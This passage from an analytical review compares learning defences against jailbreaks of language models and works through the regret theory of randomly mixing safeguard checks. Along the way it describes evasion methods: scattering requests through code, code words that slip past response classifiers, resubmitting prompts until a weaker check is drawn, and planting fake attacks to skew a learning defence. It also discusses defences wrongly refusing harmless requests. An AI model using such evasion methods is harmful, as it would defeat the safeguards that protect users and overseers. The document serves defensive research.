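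Yang and colleagues simulated ten waves of attack, each of a different kind. In each wave, they trained the guard on about 50 prompts, one at a time, and tested it on 50 others. It reached its best catch rate after a median of two updates, although the slowest wave took 38. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four. When a single guard went through all ten waves without a restart, it ended up catching every test prompt. But the researchers tested it only on the attack it had just learned, so they didn't check whether it still caught the earlier ones.

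The attacks were also fixed in advance. Nobody looked at the updated guard and tried something new.

Yang and colleagues report only an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe prompts that a guard catches with the share of the prompts it blocks that are unsafe, so it is hard to judge how often AdaptiveGuard wrongly refuses safe requests. On undisguised prompts, AdaptiveGuard scored 85 percent after its updates and the larger Llama Guard scored 80. The test had 640 unsafe prompts and 314 safe ones. If the score treats unsafe prompts as the positive class, as is common, a guard that blocked everything would also score 80 percent. A guard could score 85 percent by catching 75 percent of unsafe prompts and blocking 2 percent of safe ones, or by catching 95 percent and blocking 57 percent of safe ones.

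False alarms would be another problem in real traffic. The published precision and recall imply that the detector flags about 3.5 percent of undisguised prompts as new attacks. That does little harm in a test where half the prompts are attacks. But if one prompt in 1,000 is a disguised attack, the detector would flag about 95 attacks and 3,500 other prompts out of every 100,000. In the experiments, the guard learned only from correctly flagged attacks, so the results don't show how learning from thousands of false alarms would affect it. Its training data contained only prompts of under 100 characters, so a long but innocent message might well set off an update.

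### Learning from the model's own refusals

Many jailbreak programs send a prompt, read the response, revise the prompt and try again. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) built a defence that changes during such an attack.

A small language model rewrites every prompt before it reaches the main model. This rewriter first learns from examples to recover the plain request behind a disguised one. It then learns by trial and error to produce wordings that lead the main model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well. Once in use, the system updates the rewriter after every five prompts. If the main model's response contains any of 208 stock refusal phrases, the system treats the prompt as harmful and adjusts the rewriter to make such refusals more likely. It also mixes in old training examples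 so that the rewriter doesn't forget them.

An attacker who sends dozens of slight variations on one prompt would repeatedly push the rewriter in the same direction. Kaneko and colleagues therefore split each update into a part that repeats the direction of recent updates and a part that is new, and shrink the first part to 1 percent of its size. Without this step, attack success against one of the main models was about 11 points higher.

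The tests of the defence used up to five attack programs, all of which revised their prompts against the defended model. For each program, the rewriter's earlier training data excluded that program's prompts, so that kind of attack was new to it. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded, as judged by Llama Guard.

| Main model | No defence | Rewriter without updates | Rewriter with updates |
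|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67.8 | 42.8 | 27.5 |
| OLMo 2 | 84.4 | 53.6 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3 | 94.2 | 55.0 | 32.4 |

The middle column separates the benefit of rewriting from the benefit of continued learning. Continued learning lowers attack success by a further 15 to 23 points, but more than a quarter of attacks still succeed.

Kaneko and colleagues measured the effect on harmless requests using perplexity, which is lower, and better, when the main model assigns a higher probability to a good reference answer. For GPT-4o mini, perplexity fell from 6.8 to 5.7 with the rewriter, then rose to 5.9 with updates. So the rewriter seems to help with ordinary questions, and the updates seem to slightly reduce that benefit. But perplexity doesn't measure how many harmless requests are wrongly refused.

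Such a count would be useful because the system learns from refusals whether or not they are correct. If the main model wrongly refuses an innocent question, the system learns to refuse more questions like it. If a jailbreak succeeds, the response usually contains no refusal phrase, so the system learns nothing from it. The replayed training examples should limit the first problem but do nothing about the second. In a security game, this would be like a defender learning only from the attacks her guards stopped.

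### Updating the agent itself

Kaneko and colleagues updated a separate rewriter because they considered it impractical to keep changing the main model, which is expensive to train and may lose other abilities. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) did change the main model, in a prototype built on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model.

The agent has to follow several complicated rules in its instructions while another model talks to it and tries to make it break them. The attacking model adapts as the agent improves. The system stores recent scored conversations and uses them to adjust a set of added weights while the agent keeps working.

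Before any learning, the agent obeyed its rules in 54.3 percent of cases without the attacker and 27.2 percent with it. After 100 scenarios, it obeyed them in 75.2 percent of cases with the best of three training methods, but that figure includes scenarios the agent had learned from. On scenarios it hadn't yet reached, its average during training was 61.2 percent, which is a better guide to how it would handle new attacks. Putting past examples into the agent's prompt without changing its weights didn't help, as the agent then obeyed the rules in only 24.1 percent of cases.

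The system uses each conversation for several updates so that it needs less data. With one training method, performance improved when conversations were at most 25 updates old but collapsed when older ones were allowed. An operator would have to find a safe age limit before relying on such a system, and that limit might differ between kinds of traffic.

The agent's trainer received feedback from an automatic verifier, which checked whether each response had complied with the rules. Developers rarely have feedback this reliable for harmful content, which another model or a person has to judge. The experiment is therefore evidence that weight updates can keep up with an adapting attacker when feedback is reliable, but it doesn't test refusals of dangerous requests.

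### Writing rules from past failures

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a defense that stores written rules instead of changing any weights. Each rule describes a format that attackers use, such as a certain kind of role play, with an instruction to refuse requests in that format. The rules leave out the topic of the attack, so a rule written after an attack about hacking can also stop one about weapons.

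The memory starts empty, and the system handles each request in four steps.

1. Classify the request's format and look up at most two matching rules.
2. Decide whether to answer normally, refuse gently or refuse firmly.
3. Generate the response.
4. Rate the response for harm on a scale from 1 to 10. If the rating is 7 or more, write a new rule.

Unlike Kaneko and colleagues' rewriter, this system learns from successful attacks, but it never writes a rule about a request that the classifier in step 1 labels harmless, even when the rating in step 4 shows that the response was harmful. An attack that fools the classifier can therefore keep working.

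Hu and Hooi tested the system on three models, using 520 harmful requests and four families of attack. Without a defence, between 5 and 58 percent of attacks succeeded across models and attack families. With the rules, the success rate never exceeded 3.5 percent. On Gemini 3 Flash Preview, it fell to nearly zero after the first 20 prompts, because one good rule was often enough to stop a whole family of attacks. However, some of the figures look too good. Hu and Hooi report a 0.1 percent success rate for Gemini against three of the four families, but that is about half a request out of 520, so it can't come from a single pass through the full set.

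The attack prompts in these tests didn't change in response to the rules. Hu and Hooi say the system also withstands an adaptive attack that combines several formats, but they give no figures for it.

The system makes about three times as many model calls as an undefended model and takes 43 percent longer to respond. It also refuses more innocent requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, it wrongly refused 3.6 percent with an empty memory and 9.6 percent after it had learned rules for all four families. Hu and Hooi's abstract nevertheless says that over-refusal doesn't increase as the memory grows. They attribute the extra refusals to the classifier, which mistakes phrases such as "kill a process" for signs of an attack. But these mistakes cause extra refusals only once the memory contains rules for the classifier to trigger, so the growing memory is part of the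 cause.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) uses written rules to protect agents that run code and use other tools as well as chat. After each task, a judge, which is a second copy of the agent's model, reads the full record of what the agent did. If the agent caused harm, the system writes a policy that states when it applies, what to check and how to respond. It arranges the policies in a tree, with general ones above specific ones. Before each new task, it adds up to three relevant policies, along with the general ones above them, to the agent's instructions.

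Le and colleagues first tried fixed attacks on agents built with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one test, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker's success rate fell from 49.0 to 0.4 percent. In another, the rate at which the agent ran risky code fell from 95.6 to 11.3 percent. The system was better than all four fixed defences on six of eight such measures and slightly worse than the best of them on the other two.

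### Learning defences against attackers who adapt

Le and colleagues also ran two attack programs, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, that revise their prompts based on the defended agent's responses. Of these tests, this is the closest to a repeated game in which both sides adjust. The table gives the percentage of harmful goals the attacker achieved. The fixed defence in each row is the one of the four that did best in that row.

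| Model | Attack program | No defence | Best fixed defence | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0 | 79.7 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0 | 35.2 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3 | 23.1 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1 | 13.9 | 10.5 |

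The advantage of learning is very large on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the easiest model to attack, and mostly small on the other two. SafeHarbor, a fixed defence that looks up safety rules in a prepared memory, halves X-Teaming's success on Kimi K3, contrary to Le and colleagues' statement that the fixed defences stay near the undefended rate on that model and GLM-5.2.

The test design also favours the learning defence. Each test starts with the defence's memory empty and runs a single attack program against it, one goal after another, so the defence can learn that program's patterns, which the fixed defences cannot do. An attacker who switched programs halfway through might do considerably better. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their system may be less effective against attacks very different from those it has seen.

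In one experiment, they let the system learn from X-Teaming's attempts at 100 harmful goals on GLM-5.2, then froze one copy of its memory and let another keep growing. Over the whole run, 23.4 percent of attacks succeeded with no defence, 13.4 percent with the frozen memory and 9.4 percent with the growing one. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first 100 goals, and continued learning lowered the success rate by another four percentage points. This suggests that a developer who retrains occasionally could get much of the benefit, at least while the attacker keeps using the same program.

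In a separate run, AutoDAN-Turbo achieved 98 of 100 goals against an undefended DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a median of three attempts per goal. Against the learning defence it achieved ten, with a median of 11.5 attempts. Most of those ten came early, while the defence's memory was nearly empty. Le and colleagues suggest that an operator could avoid some of these early losses by starting with policies written from older attacks.

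The form of the memory also matters. X-Teaming succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Flash 19.7 percent of the time when the system showed the agent the past attacks themselves, 14.0 percent when it turned those attacks into policies, and 7.8 percent when it arranged the policies in a tree. By contrast, the agent tested by Fallah and colleagues gained nothing from past examples in its prompt. The tasks and models differ, so the two results don't settle whether rules or weight updates are better.

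Wrong refusals again come mainly from mistakes in the learning signal. Le and colleagues tested the system on a set of harmless agent tasks after adding 14 policies it had learned from 11 harmful episodes. The share of tasks that the agent refused rose from zero to 5.1 percent, and its overall score fell from 66.9 to 64.7. The score fell further, to 63.1, when they let the system keep learning on the harmless tasks. Some of these tasks have a legitimate goal but include a step that looks suspicious on its own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked them as harmful, and the system then wrote policies that blocked similar tasks. The effect was smaller in ordinary chat, where the share of harmless prompts that the agent answered fell from 97.6 to 96.0 percent (244 to 240 out of 250).

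### What the systems leave fixed

| System | What it learns | What it learns from | Does the attacker adapt to updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveGuard | Weights of a guard model | Prompts unlike its training data | No |
| Kaneko and colleagues | Weights of a prompt rewriter | The main model's refusals | Yes, by trial and error |
| CLaaS | Weights of the agent | Scores from a verifier | Yes |
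| Hu and Hooi | Written rules | Responses that a judge rates harmful | Not in the published figures |
| Self-Evolving Defense | Written policies | Tasks that a judge marks as harmful | Yes, by trial and error |

None of the five systems learns probabilities for choosing between safeguards. Two of the older defences that Kaneko and colleagues used for comparison randomly scramble the text of a prompt, but they don't randomly choose which check to run. One of them, SmoothLLM, let through between 50 and 62 percent of attacks on GPT-4o mini.

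The attackers in these experiments also try only to get a harmful response from the safeguard. None tries to teach it something false for later use, as a patient attacker might in a security game. Le and colleagues cite work in which attackers influenced a learning agent's later behaviour by planting false experiences in its memory. A jailbreak defence could be vulnerable in a similar way. Hu and Hooi's rules, for example, cover an attack's format and ignore its topic. If someone makes a harmful request in a format that many innocent people use, the system may write a rule that blocks those people's requests too.

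All five papers report experiments on benchmarks or in simulation rather than trials with real users. AdaptiveGuard came out of work with a company that runs an AI assistant, but Yang and colleagues tested it on prepared sets of prompts.

None of the papers proves a regret bound either. "Online learning" in the title of Kaneko and colleagues means that the defence updates while in use, and carries no guarantee about its losses. Le and colleagues come closest to the theory in how they state their goal. Over a stream of T requests, they want to minimise

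(1/T) Σ_t y_t,

where y_t is 1 if the agent does harm in round t and 0 otherwise. At the same time, the agent must complete at least a share 1 − δ of the ordinary tasks that it could complete without the defence. They include this condition because an agent that refused every request would never do harm. Their goal contains no comparison with the best fixed defence in hindsight, which a regret guarantee would require, and they measure the average harm in experiments without proving any limit on it.

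## Could a safeguard adjust its random mix of checks with a regret guarantee?

Unlike the five learning defences, the safeguard in this invented example picks its checks at random and adjusts the probabilities. An AI provider has two checks but can run only one on each request, because running both would cost too much. Check A is good at recognising role play. Check B is good at recognising a harmful request that the user has split into innocent-looking pieces. Each check stops 90 percent of the attacks it is good at recognising and 30 percent of the others.

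If the provider always ran check A, attackers would learn to split their requests, and 70 percent of attacks would get through. If it tosses a fair coin to choose the check for each request, it stops 60 percent of attacks whichever method the attackers use. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) also uses randomness to hide which network connections the defender is monitoring. Attackers must also have no control over the random choice, so *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), which studies classifiers that pick one of several models at random, requires that choice to be independent of the input.

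In practice the provider doesn't know the catch rates, and attackers may prefer one method. The provider can learn from its log with a version of multiplicative weights that counts catches instead of losses.

1. Run check A or B with probabilities proportional to their weights.
2. If the check stops an attack, credit it with 1 divided by the probability of running it. Otherwise credit it with nothing.
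3. Multiply the weight of the check by 1 + ε times its credit, and return to step 1.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the provider currently runs A on 80 percent of requests. Three logged attempts might go like this:

| Attempt | Chance of A and B | Check drawn | Result | Credit | New chance of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80%, 20% | B | Stopped | 1/0.20 = 5 | 73%, 27% |
| 2 | 73%, 27% | A | Stopped | 1/0.73 = 1.4 | 75%, 25% |
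| 3 | 75%, 25% | A | Missed | 0 | 75%, 25% |

B's catch counts as 5 to make up for the fact that the provider runs B only one time in five. A real provider would use a much smaller ε, because with this one a single lucky catch moves the odds by seven points.

This method simplifies EXP3, the algorithm from the border simulation, by dropping its uniformly random rounds. With two checks, the usual regret bound for full EXP3 is about 3.1√G, where G is the number of attacks that the better check would have stopped alone. If G is a million, a provider using full EXP3 stops at most about 3,100 fewer attacks than with the better check alone, on average over its random draws. Harmless requests earn no credit, so they don't add to the bound.

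The bound covers external regret, which is enough here because the attackers gain exactly what the provider loses. Over a long period, the provider stops at least about 60 percent of attacks, even if the attackers know the algorithm. Within this model, then, a safeguard can adjust its random mix of checks with a regret guarantee, but the model leaves out several things that matter for real safeguards.

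### The cost to harmless users

A learner that counts only catches will favour a check that blocks everything. The provider therefore needs a loss with two terms,

loss = attacks missed + c · harmless requests refused,

where c is the harm of one wrong refusal compared with one missed attack.

Refusal rates differ a lot between safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic.

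Suppose a strict check wrongly refuses 0.38 percent of harmless requests and stops 95 percent of attacks, while a lenient one wrongly refuses 0.05 percent and stops 90 percent. If 1,000 of a million requests are attacks, the strict check stops 50 more attacks but wrongly refuses about 3,300 more requests, so it is better only if one missed attack is worse than about 66 wrong refusals. The learner can account for wrong refusals by adding c/p to a check's loss for each one, where c is the weight given to a wrong refusal and p is the probability of running that check.

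The algorithm can't determine c, so the defender has to set it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such choice. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. In biology, the company accepted many false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic. It passes blocked requests to a less capable model, so wrongly blocking a request does less harm.

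### What the log has to reveal

Missed attacks often go unlabeled because nobody notices them. This does little harm to learning when the checks block requests, because a check changes the outcome, compared with running no check, only for the requests it blocks. If someone reviews all of those, the provider can raise the check's score for each real attack it blocked and lower it for each wrong refusal. A missed attack should add nothing to the score, so the provider doesn't need a label for it.

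Some safeguards, such as Kaneko and colleagues' rewriter, change the prompt instead of blocking it, and when they fail the result may look like any other conversation. Suppose both of the provider's checks work this way. One fails against 5 percent of attacks and the other against 1 percent, but the log looks the same whichever check is better. Any rule for choosing between them must therefore run the worse check at least half the time, either when the first check is better or when the second is. In that case, after a million attacks, the provider would have at least 20,000 more misses than if it had always run the better check.

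Partial monitoring is the general theory of learning when the feedback may not reveal the loss. Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, describe each problem by two tables, one with the learner's loss for every combination of action and outcome, and one with the signal it receives. They prove that with finitely many actions and outcomes, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee grows in one of four ways:

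| Class | Regret | What the learner can find out | Example with two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Zero | It has nothing to learn | Check A is at least as good on every request |
| Easy | √T | Actions that may be best reveal enough to compare them | Staff review every blocked request |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | Only some other, costly action reveals which is better | Failures are silent, but the provider can pay for audits |
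| Hopeless | T | No action reveals which is better | Failures are silent and nobody audits |

No game lies between these classes, so a regret of T^0.6, for example, is never the best possible rate. To classify a game, Bartók and colleagues look at neighbouring actions, pairs that tie for best under some mixes of outcomes. The game is easy if the learner can estimate the difference in loss between any two neighbours from the signals it gets while playing them, and hard if it needs signals from other actions. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes the distinction in terms of how much loss the learner incurs by exploring, which is small in an easy game and large in a hard one. The 2013 proof for adversarial outcomes excluded some games, such as those with duplicate actions, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification.

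A provider that reviews only what it blocks has another problem with borderline requests, because it never learns whether the ones it allowed were harmful. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) describes this as apple tasting. A grower tastes each apple he discards and learns whether it was good, but he learns nothing about the apples he sends to market. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) classes this as an easy game, with √T regret. But the provider has to refuse someone's request to find out whether it was harmful. It could learn the same thing without refusing anyone by auditing requests that it allowed.

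### Paying for audits

Suppose the provider picks 1 percent of allowed requests at random, has experts review the conversations, and finds 12 missed attacks. Each represents 100 missed attacks, so the estimate is 1,200, but with so few cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 600 to 2,100. If the log records which check ran, the provider can estimate each check's misses in the same way and resume updating the odds of using each one. This moves the game from the class called "hopeless", where no algorithm can guarantee that average regret shrinks to zero, to the class called "hard", where an algorithm can guarantee this, but only slowly.

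The provider needs to keep its logs long enough for this. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic retains customer data for 30 days, partly for research on jailbreaks. If the request is on file, an auditor can also run the check that the provider didn't draw and learn how both checks would have done. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) studies the harder case in which each label reveals the loss of only one option.

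Research on learning from few labels is called label-efficient prediction. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004) proved that regret per round can tend to zero even if the number of labels grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. The logarithm of a million is about 14, so this is a very small number of labels, but a useful guarantee takes many more. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) gives a regret bound for n options when the learner gets feedback in only k of T rounds. It is the smaller of

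2T √(2 ln n / k) and 2T² ln n / k².

With two checks and a million attacks, of which the provider audits 10,000, the first expression is about 23,500. The second is about 13,900, but it applies only if the provider learns which option is better before it acts, for example by running both checks before the model answers. If the provider audits 100,000 attacks this way, the second expression falls to about 140, while the first is still 7,400. On the audited requests the provider does better than either check alone, which makes up for most of what it loses on the others.

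Audits also cost money, and adding their cost gives the T^(2/3) rate. Suppose finding and auditing one attack costs a tenth as much as a miss. The first expression plus the cost of audits is then lowest, at about 15,500, when the provider audits about 52,000 attacks. With eight times as many attacks, the best number of audits and the total are both four times as high.

Attacks are rare, however, and the provider doesn't know in advance which requests are attacks. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a random sample must contain 10 million requests to include about 10,000 attacks. To compare two blocking checks, staff need to read only the requests on which the checks disagree, because the rest can't help determine which check is better. If each check flags two requests in 1,000, they disagree on at most 40,000 of the 10 million. Nobody would then read an attack that both checks miss, so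 staff should also read a few of the requests on which the checks agree.

*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) also suggests that a learner can use fewer labels by choosing when to ask for them. In its simulations over 50,000 rounds, a learner that did this used far fewer labels than one that saw every label, and its regret was only slightly higher.

### Attackers who try again

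Regret is a total over all attempts, but an attacker may need only one success. If the safeguards stop each independent attempt 90 percent of the time, an attacker who makes ten attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. After 44 attempts, the probability is 99 percent.

Random mixing makes this worse in one respect, because it gives the same prompt a new chance each time. Suppose that check A always stops a certain prompt and check B never does. If the provider always ran A, the prompt would never work. If it instead runs A on 75 percent of requests and B on the rest, an attacker who keeps resubmitting the prompt needs four attempts on average and gets through within ten with probability 94 percent. The provider would log 75 percent of attempts as stopped, although nearly every attacker eventually succeeds.

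Retries also break the assumption in Bartók and colleagues' partial-monitoring theorems that outcomes don't depend on the learner's actions. An attacker who returns after a failure and stops after a success makes the number of attempts depend on which checks are drawn. EXP3's guarantee still holds against attackers who react, but it bounds only external regret. Attackers who fail repeatedly also add more entries to the log than those who succeed at once, so they have more influence on the odds of each check being drawn.

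Account limits make retrying harder. If the provider closes an account after its first blocked attempt, an attacker with one account has a 10 percent chance of success instead of 65 percent. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent, a harmless user who sends 2,000 requests has a 63 percent chance of losing the account. If the provider waits for three blocks, about 8 percent of such users still lose their accounts, and the attacker's chance rises to 27 percent. The attacker can also open more accounts under either rule, and ten accounts under the one-block rule bring his chance back to 65 percent.

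The provider could instead draw a check once for each account and keep it. The attacker's chance then stays at 25 percent however often he resubmits the prompt from the same account. But with ten accounts his chance is 94 percent again, and an account that has drawn check B lets the prompt through every time, so a group of attackers could share that account. Fixed draws don't help if an attempt succeeds because of a lucky rewording of the prompt or the model's own randomness. They also slow learning, because the provider can apply new odds only when someone opens an account or when it redraws the checks.

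*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes another way to fix the randomness. The defender makes several random draws in advance, applies all of them to every input and takes a majority vote, so the same input always gets the same answer. If each draw independently stops a given attack 90 percent of the time, a majority of 11 draws lets that attack through with probability 0.0003. An attacker can still search for a prompt that beats those particular 11 draws, so the number of draws has to grow with the logarithm of the number of attacks available. The provider also has to run 11 checks on every request.

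### New methods and planted attempts

A new attack method is like an attacker type that isn't on the defender's list. The halving game showed that without a limit on the possible types, no algorithm can guarantee low Stackelberg regret. EXP3 works without a list, but it guarantees only low external regret. If a new method gets past both checks, the provider has no external regret, because neither check would have done better.

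Anthropic's earlier system, which had one classifier for prompts and another for responses, had this kind of weakness. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past the prompt classifier by scattering a request through computer code, and past the response classifier by having the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. Changing how often each classifier ran wouldn't have stopped someone who combined the two tricks. The researchers instead built a classifier that reads the response together with the prompt.

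In the tests, people tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five of them. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old system in 695,000 queries and two in the new one in 226,000. At the old rate, they would have found about four in the new system, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

An attacker can also plant fake attacks in the log. Suppose he sends 5,000 fake attacks that only check A stops, then 5,000 real ones that only check B stops. Either check alone would have stopped 5,000, so a provider that always ran A would have zero regret even though it stopped none of the real attacks.

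Raising the chance of A from 75 to 99 percent takes about 3,500 fake attempts with ε = 0.001, but fewer than 40 with ε = 0.1. A smaller ε makes this manipulation harder, but it also slows the provider's response to real attacks, as does a delay before using the log.

The provider could limit the credit that can come from any one account, so that an attacker would need many accounts. This is probably more useful than giving less credit for stopping requests that would do little harm, because an attacker who doesn't care whether his fakes succeed can make them sound as dangerous as he likes.

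### Is average regret the right goal?

If the provider learns after every attempt what both checks would have done, a sharper version of the multiplicative-weights bound caps regret at √((T/2) ln 2) over T attempts. For a million attempts, this still allows about 589 more misses than the best fixed choice.

This is a good guarantee for frequent, mild misuse, such as requests for spam. In a million attempts, 589 extra successes are 0.06 percent, and each does about as much harm as the last, so the provider should care about the total. Such attacks are also common enough to provide plenty of labels, and an attacker gains little from retrying until one message gets through.

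One successful jailbreak for help with a weapon or a cyberattack may matter more than the average loss. Someone who finds a prompt that works can reuse or publish it, so later successes aren't independent of the first. The regret bound is also measured in units of the largest possible loss. If one severe success is as bad as 1,000 mild ones, the bound allows extra harm equal to up to 589 severe successes, or 589,000 mild ones.

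A draft severity scale from Anthropic reflects this. It has five levels, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below, and rates a jailbreak higher if it works for many tasks, takes little effort to use and is easy to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a similar scale, which is also unfinished. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum's scale scores severity and likelihood separately and gives most weight to what an attacker gains beyond existing tools.

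The bypass that Amazon's researchers reported shows how serious the consequences of a single case can be. Anthropic judged it minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. The US government nevertheless imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users in June 2026. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks. A measure of average misses would have counted the bypass as only a handful of failures.

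For severe misuse, developers measure how hard it is to find a reusable attack. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, red-teamers found four attacks on the old system that worked for all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. They found one such attack on the classifier that reads the prompt and response together, after 100 hours. They spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system and found no attack that drew answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

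An attacker can also choose which company's model to attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, describes identical attacks on four leading models. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest and none for the two strongest. A provider can therefore have low regret, or even miss no attacks, while attackers get the same help from another company's model.

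### Mixing compared with stacking and retraining

Random mixing is useful mainly when the provider lacks the resources to run every check. If the provider ran both checks in the original model and blocked whatever either one flagged, it would stop 93 percent of attacks of either kind, compared with 60 percent for the fair coin, provided the checks' errors are independent. Attackers also couldn't resubmit a prompt in the hope of drawing the weaker check. But running both uses more resources and refuses more legitimate prompts, because a wrong flag from either check is enough to block one.

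*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that averaging the scores of several classifiers can be worse than using any one of them. This can happen if two attacks each fool a different classifier so badly that the average is wrong too. Both attacks then succeed against the average, while each classifier alone would have stopped one of them. The paper also proves that picking a classifier at random is never worse than using the worst one. A provider with two checks can avoid the problem with averaging by blocking whatever either check flags.

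*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in its model, for any deterministic classifier there is a randomised one that performs better. In image recognition tests under a strong attack, the paper's randomised classifier labelled 55 percent of images correctly, against 42 percent for a standard defence. This supports mixing over using a single fixed classifier, but it doesn't show that mixing beats running several checks together.

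A provider with a limited budget can often do better by using a cheap check to decide where to run an expensive one than by choosing at random. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10 percent to a larger one that costs three times as much per exchange. This costs about 43 percent as much as running the larger classifier on everything. For the same money, a provider that chose at random could run the larger classifier on 43 percent of requests, and 57 percent of attacks would never reach it. The cascade misses attacks that the small classifier fails to pass on, but its designers set the threshold so that the small classifier passed on the vast majority of known attacks.

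Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation further with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The model already produces these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. It also detects different signs of an attack than a separate classifier does, and the two together can be more robust than either alone. Their final system screens everything with a probe and checks suspicious cases with both a probe and a classifier.

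*Constitutional Classifiers* reports that checking everything adds 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model. The classifier that reads prompt and response together used about 50 percent more compute than the older pair, and the final system uses less than one-fortieth of that classifier's compute. If these ratios apply to the original figure, the final system adds about 1 percent, which is low enough that a provider doesn't need to choose between classifiers at random.

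Human reviewers will remain scarce, as will any check that needs a large model to read a long record of an agent's work. Random mixing can help there if the checks have different blind spots, attackers can't easily retry, and no quick signal shows which requests deserve attention. Even in a cascade, the provider can benefit from sending the scarce check a small random sample of the requests that the first check passed. This catches a few attacks that the first check missed and supplies labels that would otherwise require audits.

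Retraining can stop an attack that every existing check misses, which neither mixing nor stacking can do. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did this within about two weeks. A provider can combine retraining with mixing by adding each retrained classifier to the list of checks it draws from. With ten options instead of two, the regret bound for a million fully labelled attempts rises from 589 to about 1,070. But the provider can compare its results with a new classifier's only from the day it adds that classifier, so the guarantee doesn't count attacks that got through during training.
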